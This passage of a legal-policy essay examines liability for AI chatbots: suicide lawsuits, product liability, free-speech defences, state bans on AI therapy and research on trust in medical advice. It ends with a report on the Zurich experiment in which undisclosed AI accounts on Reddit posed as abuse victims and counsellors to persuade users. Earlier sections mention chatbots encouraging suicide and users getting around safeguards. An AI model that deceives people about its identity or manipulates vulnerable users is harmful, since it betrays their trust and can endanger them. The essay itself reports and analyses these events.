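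Fear of defamation suits better explains caution about real people. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had described him as a criminal in a bribery scandal he had helped expose. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names, including his. A newspaper that made the same mistake would have printed a correction and kept using his name.

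## Chatbots and people in court after a suicide

Several families have sued chatbot companies after a relative who had confided in a chatbot died by suicide. They argue that the chatbot's words or design contributed to the death. Unlike Walters or Starbuck, they don't have to show that it wrote anything false. American courts had already considered when a state may punish a person for words that contributed to a suicide, and two of their decisions show what the law requires of a human speaker.

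### Two people whose words contributed to a suicide

William Melchert-Dinkel of Minnesota replied to people who had posted on suicide websites. He pretended to be a young nurse who was suicidal too, won their trust and urged them to end their lives. Two of them died, a man in England and a young woman in Canada. A trial court convicted him under a state law that made it a crime to intentionally advise, encourage or assist another person's suicide.

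In *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert–Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court struck "advise" and "encourage" from the state's law on assisting suicide. Suicide is not a crime in Minnesota, England or Canada, so the court couldn't treat Melchert–Dinkel's messages as incitement to a crime or as part of one. The state therefore had to show that its law served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. The ban on encouragement failed this test because it also covered people who merely supported someone's choice or defended suicide as a moral position. The ban on assistance passed, and the court held that words alone can count as assistance if they give a particular person what they need to end their life.

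One justice dissented on that last point. He thought assistance required an action, and that the majority's reading might make it a crime to publish a book describing suicides. The majority replied that the law applied only to speech aimed at an individual, not to public discussion. The court sent the case back, and the trial judge convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting the man's suicide.

Michelle Carter was 17 when her boyfriend died in Massachusetts in 2014. She had urged him by text message to kill himself. Massachusetts had no law against encouraging suicide, so prosecutors charged her with involuntary manslaughter and had to prove that she had caused the death through wanton or reckless conduct. The trial judge didn't think her text messages were enough to convict her. He convicted her in 2017 because, after her boyfriend broke off the attempt, she told him by phone to resume it and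 didn't call anyone to help him. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019).

Both courts looked for a close causal link between particular words and a death, and in Carter's case the judge found it in one phone call. Intent doesn't explain the different outcomes. Melchert-Dinkel deceived strangers and tried to persuade them to let him watch them die, yet the court overturned his conviction for encouraging their suicides, while Carter's manslaughter conviction required only recklessness.

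The courts disagreed about one argument. Minnesota's prosecutors said the messages lost their protection because they were part of a crime, but the crime was sending those messages, so the Minnesota court called the argument circular. The Massachusetts court accepted a similar argument when it treated Carter's words as her means of committing manslaughter. A person who encourages a suicide is therefore less likely to be prosecuted in some states than in others, but risks prosecution in both Minnesota and Massachusetts if the words contribute directly to the death.

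### The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose service Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that courts had thrown out similar suits over music, films and video games, and that users had a right to receive the chatbot's words.

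In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. According to Courthouse News, she wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", and that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". An Associated Press story published by the Free Speech Center adds the qualification "at this stage", and reports that she let the company invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's words.

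The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that helped to bring the suit, says the judge found that the outputs are not protected because they lack human intention. She did not go that far. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* more accurately calls the ruling a "punt". Conway refused to allow an early appeal, and the case settled in January 2026, so no appellate court has reviewed her decision, as *The Listener's First Amendment* points out.

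*Raine v. OpenAI* is still pending. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, who had confided in ChatGPT. According to Stanger and Schneier, OpenAI argued in its answer to the suit that the claims would restrict protected speech, that it offers ChatGPT "as is" with no promise of accuracy, and that the boy had got around its safeguards. In February 2026 a California court combined *Raine* with 11 other cases for joint handling in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the free-speech defence in any of them.

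The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims among the first eight of these cases. The people who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. In four of the suits, the families argue that OpenAI was negligent because it violated California's criminal ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one of the four also alleges manslaughter. Melchert-Dinkel and Carter were accused of the same kinds of crime, so here the families are asking the court to hold the company to a human standard. That may be difficult because the California law requires someone to have acted deliberately, and as in the defamation cases, nobody at the company had read the words before the user did. The law also forbids encouraging suicide, which Minnesota's court decided a state could not do.

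In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count 13 new complaints from two days in October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they weren't. This approach largely avoids the argument over whether a chatbot's output is speech, because it targets the company's own statements. Anyone who sold a dangerous product while calling it safe could face the same accusation.

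Google faces similar suits over Gemini. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* describes a suit by the family of a Florida man named Gavalas as apparently the first wrongful-death case about that chatbot. In June 2026, plaintiffs in a suicide case against Google told a federal judge that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all", according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026).

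### What changes if a chatbot is a product

Under strict product liability, someone scalded because a kettle's handle came off can sue the manufacturer without showing that anybody meant harm or was careless. They have to prove that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The defect can be a design that makes every kettle of that model dangerous, or a missing warning. In California, if the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

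The same rule would matter a lot in a chatbot case. Minnesota had to prove that Melchert-Dinkel acted intentionally, and Massachusetts that Carter was reckless. A family suing over a defective chatbot would not need to prove the state of mind of the chatbot or its maker. They could argue, for instance, that the company designed it to agree with users too readily and that a safer design was available. They would still have to prove that the defect caused the death, which is hard when the person had other reasons for despair.

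Strict liability applies only to products. People who sell services, such as accountants and hairdressers, are normally liable only if they were careless. Character Technologies therefore argued that it ran a service, and National Law Review reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service".

Bambauer's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* explains that Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the "ideas or expressions" in it. A missing age check is a defect in the app, while a chatbot's remark about death looks more like an idea or expression, even if the boy could read it only because nobody had checked his age.

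Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, replies that the label "product" changes nothing, because a book is a product too. But courts have long distinguished a book's contents from the physical object. A publisher would be liable under product law for a binding that cut a reader's hand. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, describes two people who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate a poisonous species they had identified as safe, and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost in 1991. The federal appeals court held that product liability doesn't cover the ideas in a book. It accepted that navigation charts for pilots are products, because people use them like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product too.

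A conversation about despair seems closer to the book than to the compass. So the families' strongest design claims are probably about defects that a company could fix without deciding what its chatbot may write, such as missing age checks or a failure to interrupt a conversation that has gone on all night. The claim that a model is too agreeable is harder to classify. Companies produce agreeableness through training, as OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o showed, but they can correct it only by changing the words that users receive.

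Courts have begun to draw this line for social media. In 2023 a California judge ruled that social networks are not products for this purpose but let young users sue them for negligence, so a plaintiff can sue without showing that the platform is a product. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* describes a later ruling, in a case against Meta and YouTube that had gone to a jury. The court rejected Meta's free-speech defence by separating liability for a platform's design from liability for what people post on it. That ruling may matter more for chatbots than Conway's decision because it followed a full trial. But a chatbot's design is harder to separate from its sentences than a social network's recommendations and notifications are from its users' posts.

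Product law also reaches more defendants, whereas there is rarely anyone else to sue when a person says something cruel. Conway kept the two founders in the case, as well as Google, because of its alleged role in developing Character.AI's technology. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* warns that such suits could involve an AI product's whole supply chain.

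### What a friend, a publisher and a therapist owe

Americans generally have no legal duty to rescue each other, so someone who hears a friend talk about suicide may change the subject or go home without being liable. Even people who offer counselling may have no duty to do more. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the pastors who had been counselling him. California's supreme court held that the pastors had no legal duty to refer him to a professional.

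Publishers and musicians have even more protection. The same year, a California appeals court dismissed a suit against Ozzy Osbourne by the parents of a 19-year-old who died by suicide after listening to his records. Character Technologies cited a long line of such cases, and AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* agrees that there are many. There are also exceptions, such as a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. A federal appeals court allowed it in 1997, but only after the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help murderers.

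Therapists have a greater duty because patients rely on their training. They have to take reasonable professional care, which includes noticing and responding to signs that a patient may be suicidal, and a family can sue if they don't. In California, a therapist who learns that a patient seriously threatens another person may also have to protect that person. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it had no duty to warn anyone and couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

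| Who is answerable | Usual duty to a suicidal person | What a family generally has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| A friend | None to intervene | Harmful conduct that caused the death, not mere silence |
| A publisher or musician | None to anticipate how one reader or listener will react | That the work falls outside First Amendment protection |
| A therapist | Reasonable professional care | Carelessness that contributed to the death |
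| A company, if its chatbot is a service | Reasonable care, if a court recognises a duty | Carelessness that contributed to the death |
| A company, if its chatbot is a product | A design and warnings free of defects | A defect that caused the death |

In principle, then, product liability holds a chatbot's maker to a stricter standard than even a therapist faces. The difference is smaller in practice, because asking whether a safer design was worth its cost is much like asking whether the designer took reasonable care. People can also face harsher penalties. Carter went to jail, while a company that loses one of these suits pays damages.

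In one evening, a chatbot may discuss a film like a friend, summarise a book like a publisher, and respond to a confession as a therapist might. An essay on The Volokh Conspiracy about careless AI speech warns that existing rules on duty could be too broad, too narrow or both, depending on which comparison a court picks. A court that compared the chatbot to a friend would excuse almost anything, though a friend doesn't charge a subscription or talk to millions of people. If the court compared it to a therapist, the company might owe professional care to someone who had only asked for help with homework.

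Legislators can create a duty directly. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The law imposes no similar requirement on a friend or a novelist. A suit filed against Google in November 2026 relies on the California law and also claims defective design and negligence, according to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026). The case concerns a 13-year-old who used Gemini on a school laptop.

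### Whether chatbot output is protected speech, and whose

A company that invokes the First Amendment has to explain whose freedom a lawsuit would restrict. It could be the company's freedom, the user's freedom to write the prompt, or the user's freedom to read the answer.

Barthold argues in the company's favour that when AI firms select training data, set goals for a model's behaviour and decide what it will refuse, they make editorial choices like those the Supreme Court has protected for newspapers, parade organisers and social networks. Stanger and Schneier report that xAI took this position in a federal court in Colorado, where it called every choice in building Grok an expressive act.

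The rulebooks that OpenAI and Anthropic have published support the argument that a chatbot's output reflects its maker's editorial judgment, but they support it more strongly for some outputs than for others. Claude is following a policy that people at Anthropic chose and defended when it refuses to tell a white lie. But if a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager, it is breaking its maker's rules, so the company can hardly call the result its own editorial judgment.

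The Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) allows for this distinction. The Court protected social networks when they sort posts by their own editorial standards, but didn't decide whether the same protection covers algorithms that respond only to what users seem to like. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners leave the decisions to an AI tool. The Tech Justice Law Project says Conway relied on this opinion.

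In other settings, the user who writes the prompt has a good claim to be the speaker. FIRE's *The case for treating adults as adults* compares AI to the printing press and argues that a person decides what to ask, keep and publish. That describes someone who uses ChatGPT to draft a protest flyer, but it fits the suicide cases poorly because nobody is suing over what the user wrote.

The reader's claim is stronger, and it is the one Conway accepted in part. Barthold supports it by citing *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring people to tell the post office that they wished to receive foreign political propaganda. He warns that without protection, a government could order chatbots to avoid subjects such as Gaza or the horrors of slavery.

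This is a good reason to protect chatbots from censorship by officials, but a lawsuit over a death is a different threat. It doesn't directly restrict which opinions a company's chatbot may express, though it could still affect other readers. AEI notes that Garcia wanted a court order that would have changed how Character.AI worked. A company facing large damages might also make its chatbot avoid discussing death and grief altogether, which would leave someone who had just lost a parent worse off.

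FIRE fears that companies will have to treat every adult as if they were on suicide watch. It says courts have long refused to hold speakers liable for the psychological effects of their words, and notes that Orson Welles faced no formal penalty after his 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion alarmed listeners. The concern about adults is reasonable, since three of the five people in the first wrongful-death claims were adults. But a chatbot responds to one person's confessions, sometimes for months, while Welles gave everyone the same broadcast. Minnesota's court upheld the state's ban on assisting suicide largely because it covered only speech aimed at an individual. By that reasoning, a chatbot's private reply is closer to Melchert-Dinkel's messages than to a radio play.

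Other writers deny that chatbot output is speech. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* draws on the computational linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors, who argued in 2021 that a language model combines words by probability, with no intent to communicate. This argument is weaker against readers' rights than against a company's speech rights, because readers can learn from a text whether or not anyone meant it.

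Stanger and Schneier accuse AI companies in general of the same inconsistency as Google. They say the companies call their systems' output human speech when a state or a plaintiff tries to regulate it, but blame the machine or the user when it causes harm. They call this "agency without accountability", which no human speaker has ever had, and cite Carter's conviction as an example of how the law treats people. They would make companies liable for whatever their systems produce unless a person adopts the words.

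They are right about the inconsistency, but lawyers routinely plead alternative defences. A newspaper, for example, may argue both that its story was true and that the First Amendment protects it even if it wasn't. Their remedy would be stricter than the human standard they invoke. Massachusetts punished Carter for reckless conduct that caused a death, whereas their rule, as stated, would impose liability without recklessness or a defect.

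AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* takes a middle position. It would protect AI output but allow rules that serve an important purpose other than suppressing speech, restrict little more speech than necessary, and leave people other ways to communicate. A requirement that chatbots remind children to take breaks might pass this test, while a ban on discussing suicide would probably fail. Conway's distinction between an app's defects and its ideas leads to similar results without settling whether the output is speech. That distinction seems the most workable approach for now, because it lets families sue over decisions that people at a company made and keeps courts from judging individual sentences as if a person had chosen them.

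### What the companies changed

Character Technologies announced suicide-prevention resources on the day Garcia sued, according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. The resources included a message directing users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line, which people in the United States can reach by calling or texting 988. The company later introduced a separate model for teenagers and reports for their parents. In November 2025, after more families had sued, it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

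On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A month later it introduced parental controls, which can alert a parent if a teenager appears to be in acute distress. It also began estimating users' ages, and errors in those estimates were later one reason its plans for erotica failed. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o, the model involved in many of the suits, from ChatGPT.

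The timing suggests that the lawsuits influenced both companies, which fits the corporate liability explanation. But the companies were also under pressure from regulators and the press, and no court had ordered any of these changes. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states whose attorneys general sued in October 2026 call OpenAI's safety measures a façade and say that users can easily get around some of them.

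Most of the new rules concern children, and they resemble what is already expected of adults who work with children. A school counsellor who learns that a pupil is in danger would normally have to tell someone, while a teenager's friend may keep the secret. Character Technologies' ban is stricter than the standard for either, because teenagers aren't forbidden to talk to adults in general when one adult is dangerous.

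OpenAI also changed how ChatGPT responds to distressed adults. In October 2025 it said that more than 170 clinicians had helped it revise the model's answers, and estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be roughly 1.2 million people a week. The number of people affected is therefore a better reason for caution here than it is with an insulting poem.

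## Therapy and health advice from a chatbot, a friend and a book

The families in the suicide cases are suing over conversations that have already happened. Several American states now go further and ban companies from offering AI therapy at all. The best-known of these laws took effect in Illinois on 1 August 2025.

### What Illinois forbids

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* restricts therapy by people as well as by AI, though people usually describe it as a ban on AI therapy. Only a licensed professional may conduct therapy offered or advertised to the public in Illinois, and the rule expressly covers therapy delivered by AI over the internet. Therapy means any service provided to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. After a hearing, the state's professional regulator can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the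 harm and the circumstances.

The Act also limits what licensed therapists may do with AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing and keeping records, though they need the client's written consent before using it on a recorded session. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, draft a treatment plan that nobody reviews, detect emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients. Therapeutic communication includes reassuring a distressed person in a professional setting. The Act doesn't stop a clinic's receptionist from comforting a client who phones in tears, but a therapist can't let a chatbot that answers the phone do the same. These limits apply only to AI, which is probably the clearest asymmetry in the law.

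The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. Peer support has to come from individuals with "lived experience" of mental illness or addiction, which rules out a chatbot. A company might try to claim the self-help exemption, since the Act doesn't specify whether a chatbot can count as self-help material. The Act plainly covers an app presented as a therapist, but it is unclear whether a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT provides therapy when someone who opened it for a recipe starts describing panic attacks.

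The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the makers of Ash, a chatbot built for therapy, were urging people in Illinois who downloaded it to write to their legislators. They complained that the law had banned apps like theirs without affecting the chatbots it was meant for. So far, there seem to have been no publicised fines under the Act and no court ruling on whether it is constitutional.

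### What other states forbid

Six states have laws aimed at AI therapy, according to *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a guide published by an app maker. Rhode Island copied the structure of the Illinois law almost word for word in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version the same month. Tennessee forbids only advertising or presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. Utah allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they aren't human and bars companies from selling what users type.

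Nevada forbids companies from implying that their AI is a therapist or a doctor. It also forbids them from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. The second ban therefore depends on a comparison with humans, since it covers only what a person would need a licence to do.

Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, adds Colorado and Maine to the list and leaves out Utah. The word "ban" overstates Tennessee's law, since a company there can offer the same conversations if it describes them more modestly. Other laws cover companion chatbots, which people use for company and role-play. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that these laws commonly prohibit misrepresenting licensed professional services.

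California nearly joined the stricter states when its legislature passed a bill that would have reserved psychotherapy for licensed professionals. The bill passed 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

Pennsylvania instead went to court, suing Character.AI in May 2026 over characters that claimed to hold medical licences. A reporter for the news site Spotlight PA then tried other companies' chatbots and found that chatbots on five sites gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*).

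A person who invented a licence number and diagnosed strangers would also be in trouble, so here Pennsylvania is asking for the same standard that applies to people. The companies could compare their characters to actors, who may play doctors without a licence. That comparison seems fair when the user writes the part, as the reporter sometimes did by entering a description of a doctor. It is weaker for a ready-made character such as "Psychologist", which describes itself as an expert in "empathy" and "active listening", according to CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026).

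Pennsylvania may collect little even if it wins, because Character.AI's owner was in bankruptcy by October 2026. That month, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the proceedings. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says they want any sale of the business to protect children and the private conversations it has stored.

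### The same advice from other people

Suppose a woman in Chicago can't sleep because she is worried. Someone suggests that she write down her worries every evening and limit herself to 15 minutes of thinking about them. This is a common exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Whether the suggestion is legal under the Illinois Act depends on who makes it and how they describe what they are doing.

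| Who makes the suggestion | Position under the Illinois Act |
|---|---|
| A friend | Free to make it, because a friend isn't offering a service to the public |
| A priest, or a volunteer who has recovered from anxiety | Exempt, as religious counselling or peer support |
| The author of a self-help book | Exempt, if the book doesn't purport to offer therapy |
| An unlicensed coach | Up to $10,000 per violation if the service amounts to therapy |
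| A licensed therapist | Free to make it, but not to have a chatbot make it to a client |
| A company with a therapy chatbot | Up to $10,000 per violation |

The chatbot clearly faces stricter rules than the friend or the book. But a coach who offers to treat anxiety without a licence faces the same prohibition and maximum penalty as the company. It is similarly unclear whether the prohibition covers coaches who promise only to build confidence and apps sold for "wellbeing", since either could be said to improve someone's mental health.

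The Act treats the coach and the chatbot equally as long as neither has a licence, but only the coach can get one, by studying and passing the exams. The Act defines a licensed professional as an individual, so no chatbot can qualify, however good its results.

Holding chatbots to a stricter standard than books is harder to defend. *Feeling Good: The New Mood Therapy* (1980), by the psychiatrist David Burns, teaches readers to treat their own low moods with exercises from cognitive therapy. A strict official might say that the book purports to offer therapy, but Illinois would be very unlikely to fine the publisher, and the First Amendment would probably prevent it. A chatbot that took a user through the same exercises, one question at a time, could be illegal there.

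American courts also protect publishers whose books are dangerously wrong. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the mushroom-guide case, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court rejected a negligence claim as well as the product liability claim. It held that the publisher had no duty to investigate whether its books were accurate. Nor did the court require a warning, since the publisher could not have known what to warn readers about without checking the text. The judges cited similar outcomes for the publishers of a nursing textbook whose constipation remedy had injured a student and of a diet book whose reader had died of complications.

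An AI company only partly resembles Putnam. Putnam didn't write or edit the mushroom guide but bought finished copies from a British publisher, and the plaintiffs didn't sue the guide's two authors. A chatbot has no separate author to sue, and its maker can test its answers before releasing it. The Ninth Circuit also accepted that a publisher can take on a duty to check, and cited a magazine that was held liable for a product carrying its seal of approval. A company that advertises its chatbot as clinically proven seems closer to that magazine than to Putnam.

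*Winter* therefore gives an AI company only modest help if bad advice injures someone. The case is more useful as a contrast with the Illinois law, which applies before anyone is hurt. *Winter* lets a publisher sell a mushroom guide without checking it, while the Illinois law bars companies from offering a therapy chatbot even if every answer is sound.

The best defence of holding chatbots to a stricter standard than books is that a chatbot responds to its user. Its replies depend on what the user confides, so it can adapt to their despair or agree with their delusions, and the user may come to rely on it. A book such as *Feeling Good* can't respond in this way, and a reader who finds a chapter useless can put it down. That is a reason to regulate chatbots more like counsellors, who need licences, than like books.

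### Whether people trust the machine more

If people see a chatbot's advice as more expert than a person's, that would justify holding chatbots to a somewhat stricter standard. The evidence on whether they do is mixed, and how people judge the advice depends a lot on whether they know it comes from a machine.

People tend to trust medical advice less when they think AI was involved. In two studies, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people identical medical advice. They told some that it came from a physician, some that it came from an AI, and the rest that it came from a physician using AI. Participants who thought AI was involved, even alongside a physician, found the advice less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow it.

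People also seem less forgiving of a machine's bad advice. In *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, participants read about an adviser on a healthcare platform whose incorrect medical advice cost a user money. The researchers randomly described the adviser as a human, an AI with humanlike traits or an AI in mechanical terms. Participants blamed the human less and trusted the human more, but how the AI was described made no significant difference. This resembles the crash experiments, in which people were slightly harder on machine drivers. But the researchers measured trust after the mistake, so the result may reflect forgiveness more than whom people would have believed at the start.

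The pattern changes when the source is hidden. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, gave 300 people answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors on an online health platform. The rest came from a language model, and physicians had sorted these into accurate and inaccurate ones. Participants couldn't reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They rated the accurate AI answers as more trustworthy than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate ones as about equally trustworthy. Many said they would follow the inaccurate advice.

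A chatbot's authority therefore seems to come mainly from how it writes, and labeling it as AI reduces that authority. This supports laws against pretending to be a doctor or a therapist, such as Nevada's and Tennessee's, and Utah's requirement to disclose that a chatbot isn't human. It gives less support to the Illinois rule, which applies even if every message carries a warning that no human is involved. But in the experiment by Reis and colleagues, labels also made people less willing to follow advice that was just as good as the physician's.

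People can trust advice without using it well. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 35%, which was no better than the control group.

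Part of the problem was that users left out important symptoms, and some didn't follow the model's correct suggestions. People who deferred to the model would have done better. But the participants worked through invented cases with models from 2024, and someone in real distress who has chosen to confide in a chatbot may be much more willing to believe it.

### What strict rules cost people without a therapist

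A law that removes therapy chatbots does little harm to someone who sees a therapist every week, but many people don't have that option. Nicholas Jacobson, a researcher at Dartmouth College, has said that for every available provider in the United States there are about 1,600 people with depression or anxiety alone.

Jacobson's team ran the first randomized trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI, reported in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025). The team recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Half used the chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks while the other half waited for access. Among those with depression, scores on a standard symptom questionnaire fell by 6.1 points on average with Therabot and by 2.6 without it. Anxiety also fell more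 in the Therabot group.

These are large improvements, but people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which can exaggerate the benefit of any treatment. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in if someone was in danger. The trial shows that a carefully supervised chatbot was better than waiting, but not that it is as good as a therapist or would be as safe without the supervision.

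In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety Using a Fully Automated Conversational Agent*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) gave 70 young adults either Woebot, a chatbot with replies written in advance, or an electronic book about depression in students. After two weeks, depression had fallen more in the Woebot group, while anxiety had fallen in both. The trial was short and small, and Darcy had founded the company behind Woebot. Even so, it makes the law's preference for books look odd, since someone who can't get a therapist may do better with the chatbot than with a book.

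Woebot's maker closed the app in 2025. The company's founder, Alison Darcy, said this was largely because federal authorisation was costly and difficult to get. General-purpose chatbots, which companies don't sell as treatment, didn't need authorisation.

Professional bodies reply that people in distress deserve qualified care, not a cheaper substitute. In November 2025, the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory warning people not to rely on chatbots and wellness apps in place of a mental health professional. The sponsors of the vetoed bill included California's associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, according to the California Legislature's *Mental health professionals*. The Office of Senator Padilla, the bill's author, said that AI can be a tool for licensed professionals, "but it cannot be the professional itself". In *What AI mental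 health support looks like as California sets new limits* (Vargas, 2026), some therapists and AI developers similarly say that the technology could still have a role as a support tool.

There is evidence for the concern. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested how language models responded to people with symptoms such as delusions or suicidal thoughts. The models responded inappropriately about a fifth of the time, and a small group of human therapists did so far less often. That comparison is fair for someone choosing between a chatbot and a therapist. For someone who would not otherwise see a therapist, the researchers would have had to compare the models with a friend, a book or no help at all.

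Therapists also have an interest in the outcome. *Illinois enacts act prohibiting AI therapy* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025) quotes a statement that gives "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers as one of the law's aims, although the Act's statement of purpose mentions only people seeking help. The safety argument can still be right even if therapists want to keep out competitors, since licensed doctors had the same interest in keeping out quacks. But that interest is a reason to ask whether a narrower law would protect patients equally well.

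The professionals' reply is strongest against untested chatbots that people use for therapy without supervision, but the Illinois law may not cover these if they are never presented as therapists. The reply is weaker against a product like Therabot, which could not be offered to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducted the therapy. A state could instead approve therapy chatbots much as regulators approve medicines, once the chatbot had passed trials and the company had arranged for a human to take over in an emergency. Utah has taken a small step in that direction. Moen notes that a company there gains a legal defence if it files a safety policy for its chatbot.

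## The undisclosed AI commenters on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview from November 2024 to March 2025 to test whether AI could change people's minds. Unlike most users of therapy chatbots, the people who argued with these accounts didn't know they were talking to a program. The forum's members learned of the experiment on 26 April 2025, when the moderators published a notice about it.

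### What the accounts posted

The forum has almost four million members. Someone posts an opinion, for example that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more, and others argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft paper, used these deltas as its measure of persuasion.

Language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post the researchers chose, and another model picked a winner in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and the account posted the winner after a delay, usually about 15 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned posts to three kinds of reply. Generic replies drew only on the post itself. Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments.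 The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

The Decoder reports 1,783 AI comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports 34 accounts and analyses the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. In 43% of these, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a personal experience. The moderators' notice, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists some of these identities: a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

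The researchers also gave false instructions to the model that profiled users. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, they told it in its prompt that the users had "provided informed consent" and that it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy.

### The persuasion rates in the draft

Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and the third kind 9%, compared with 3% for people's comments. The draft ranks the personalised replies in the 99th percentile of the forum's users and in the 98th percentile of experts who had already earned many deltas.

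These comparisons with people are much less certain than the comparisons between the three kinds of AI reply, because the researchers didn't randomly assign posts to AI or human commenters. The AI accounts answered only posts that needed no knowledge of events after 2023, and each comment was the best of 16 drafts, while human members may reply hastily. The researchers also dropped posts that had since been deleted, leaving 478 of 1,061. If people who delete their posts are less likely to have changed their minds, this raised the AI's success rate, and the researchers don't explain in their draft whether the human rate also excludes deleted posts. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the study had no controls for other bots and trolls, some of which may have counted as human.

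In the experiment, personalising comments based on guesses about strangers' ethnicity and politics raised the persuasion rate by only about one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

### Complaint, warning and apology

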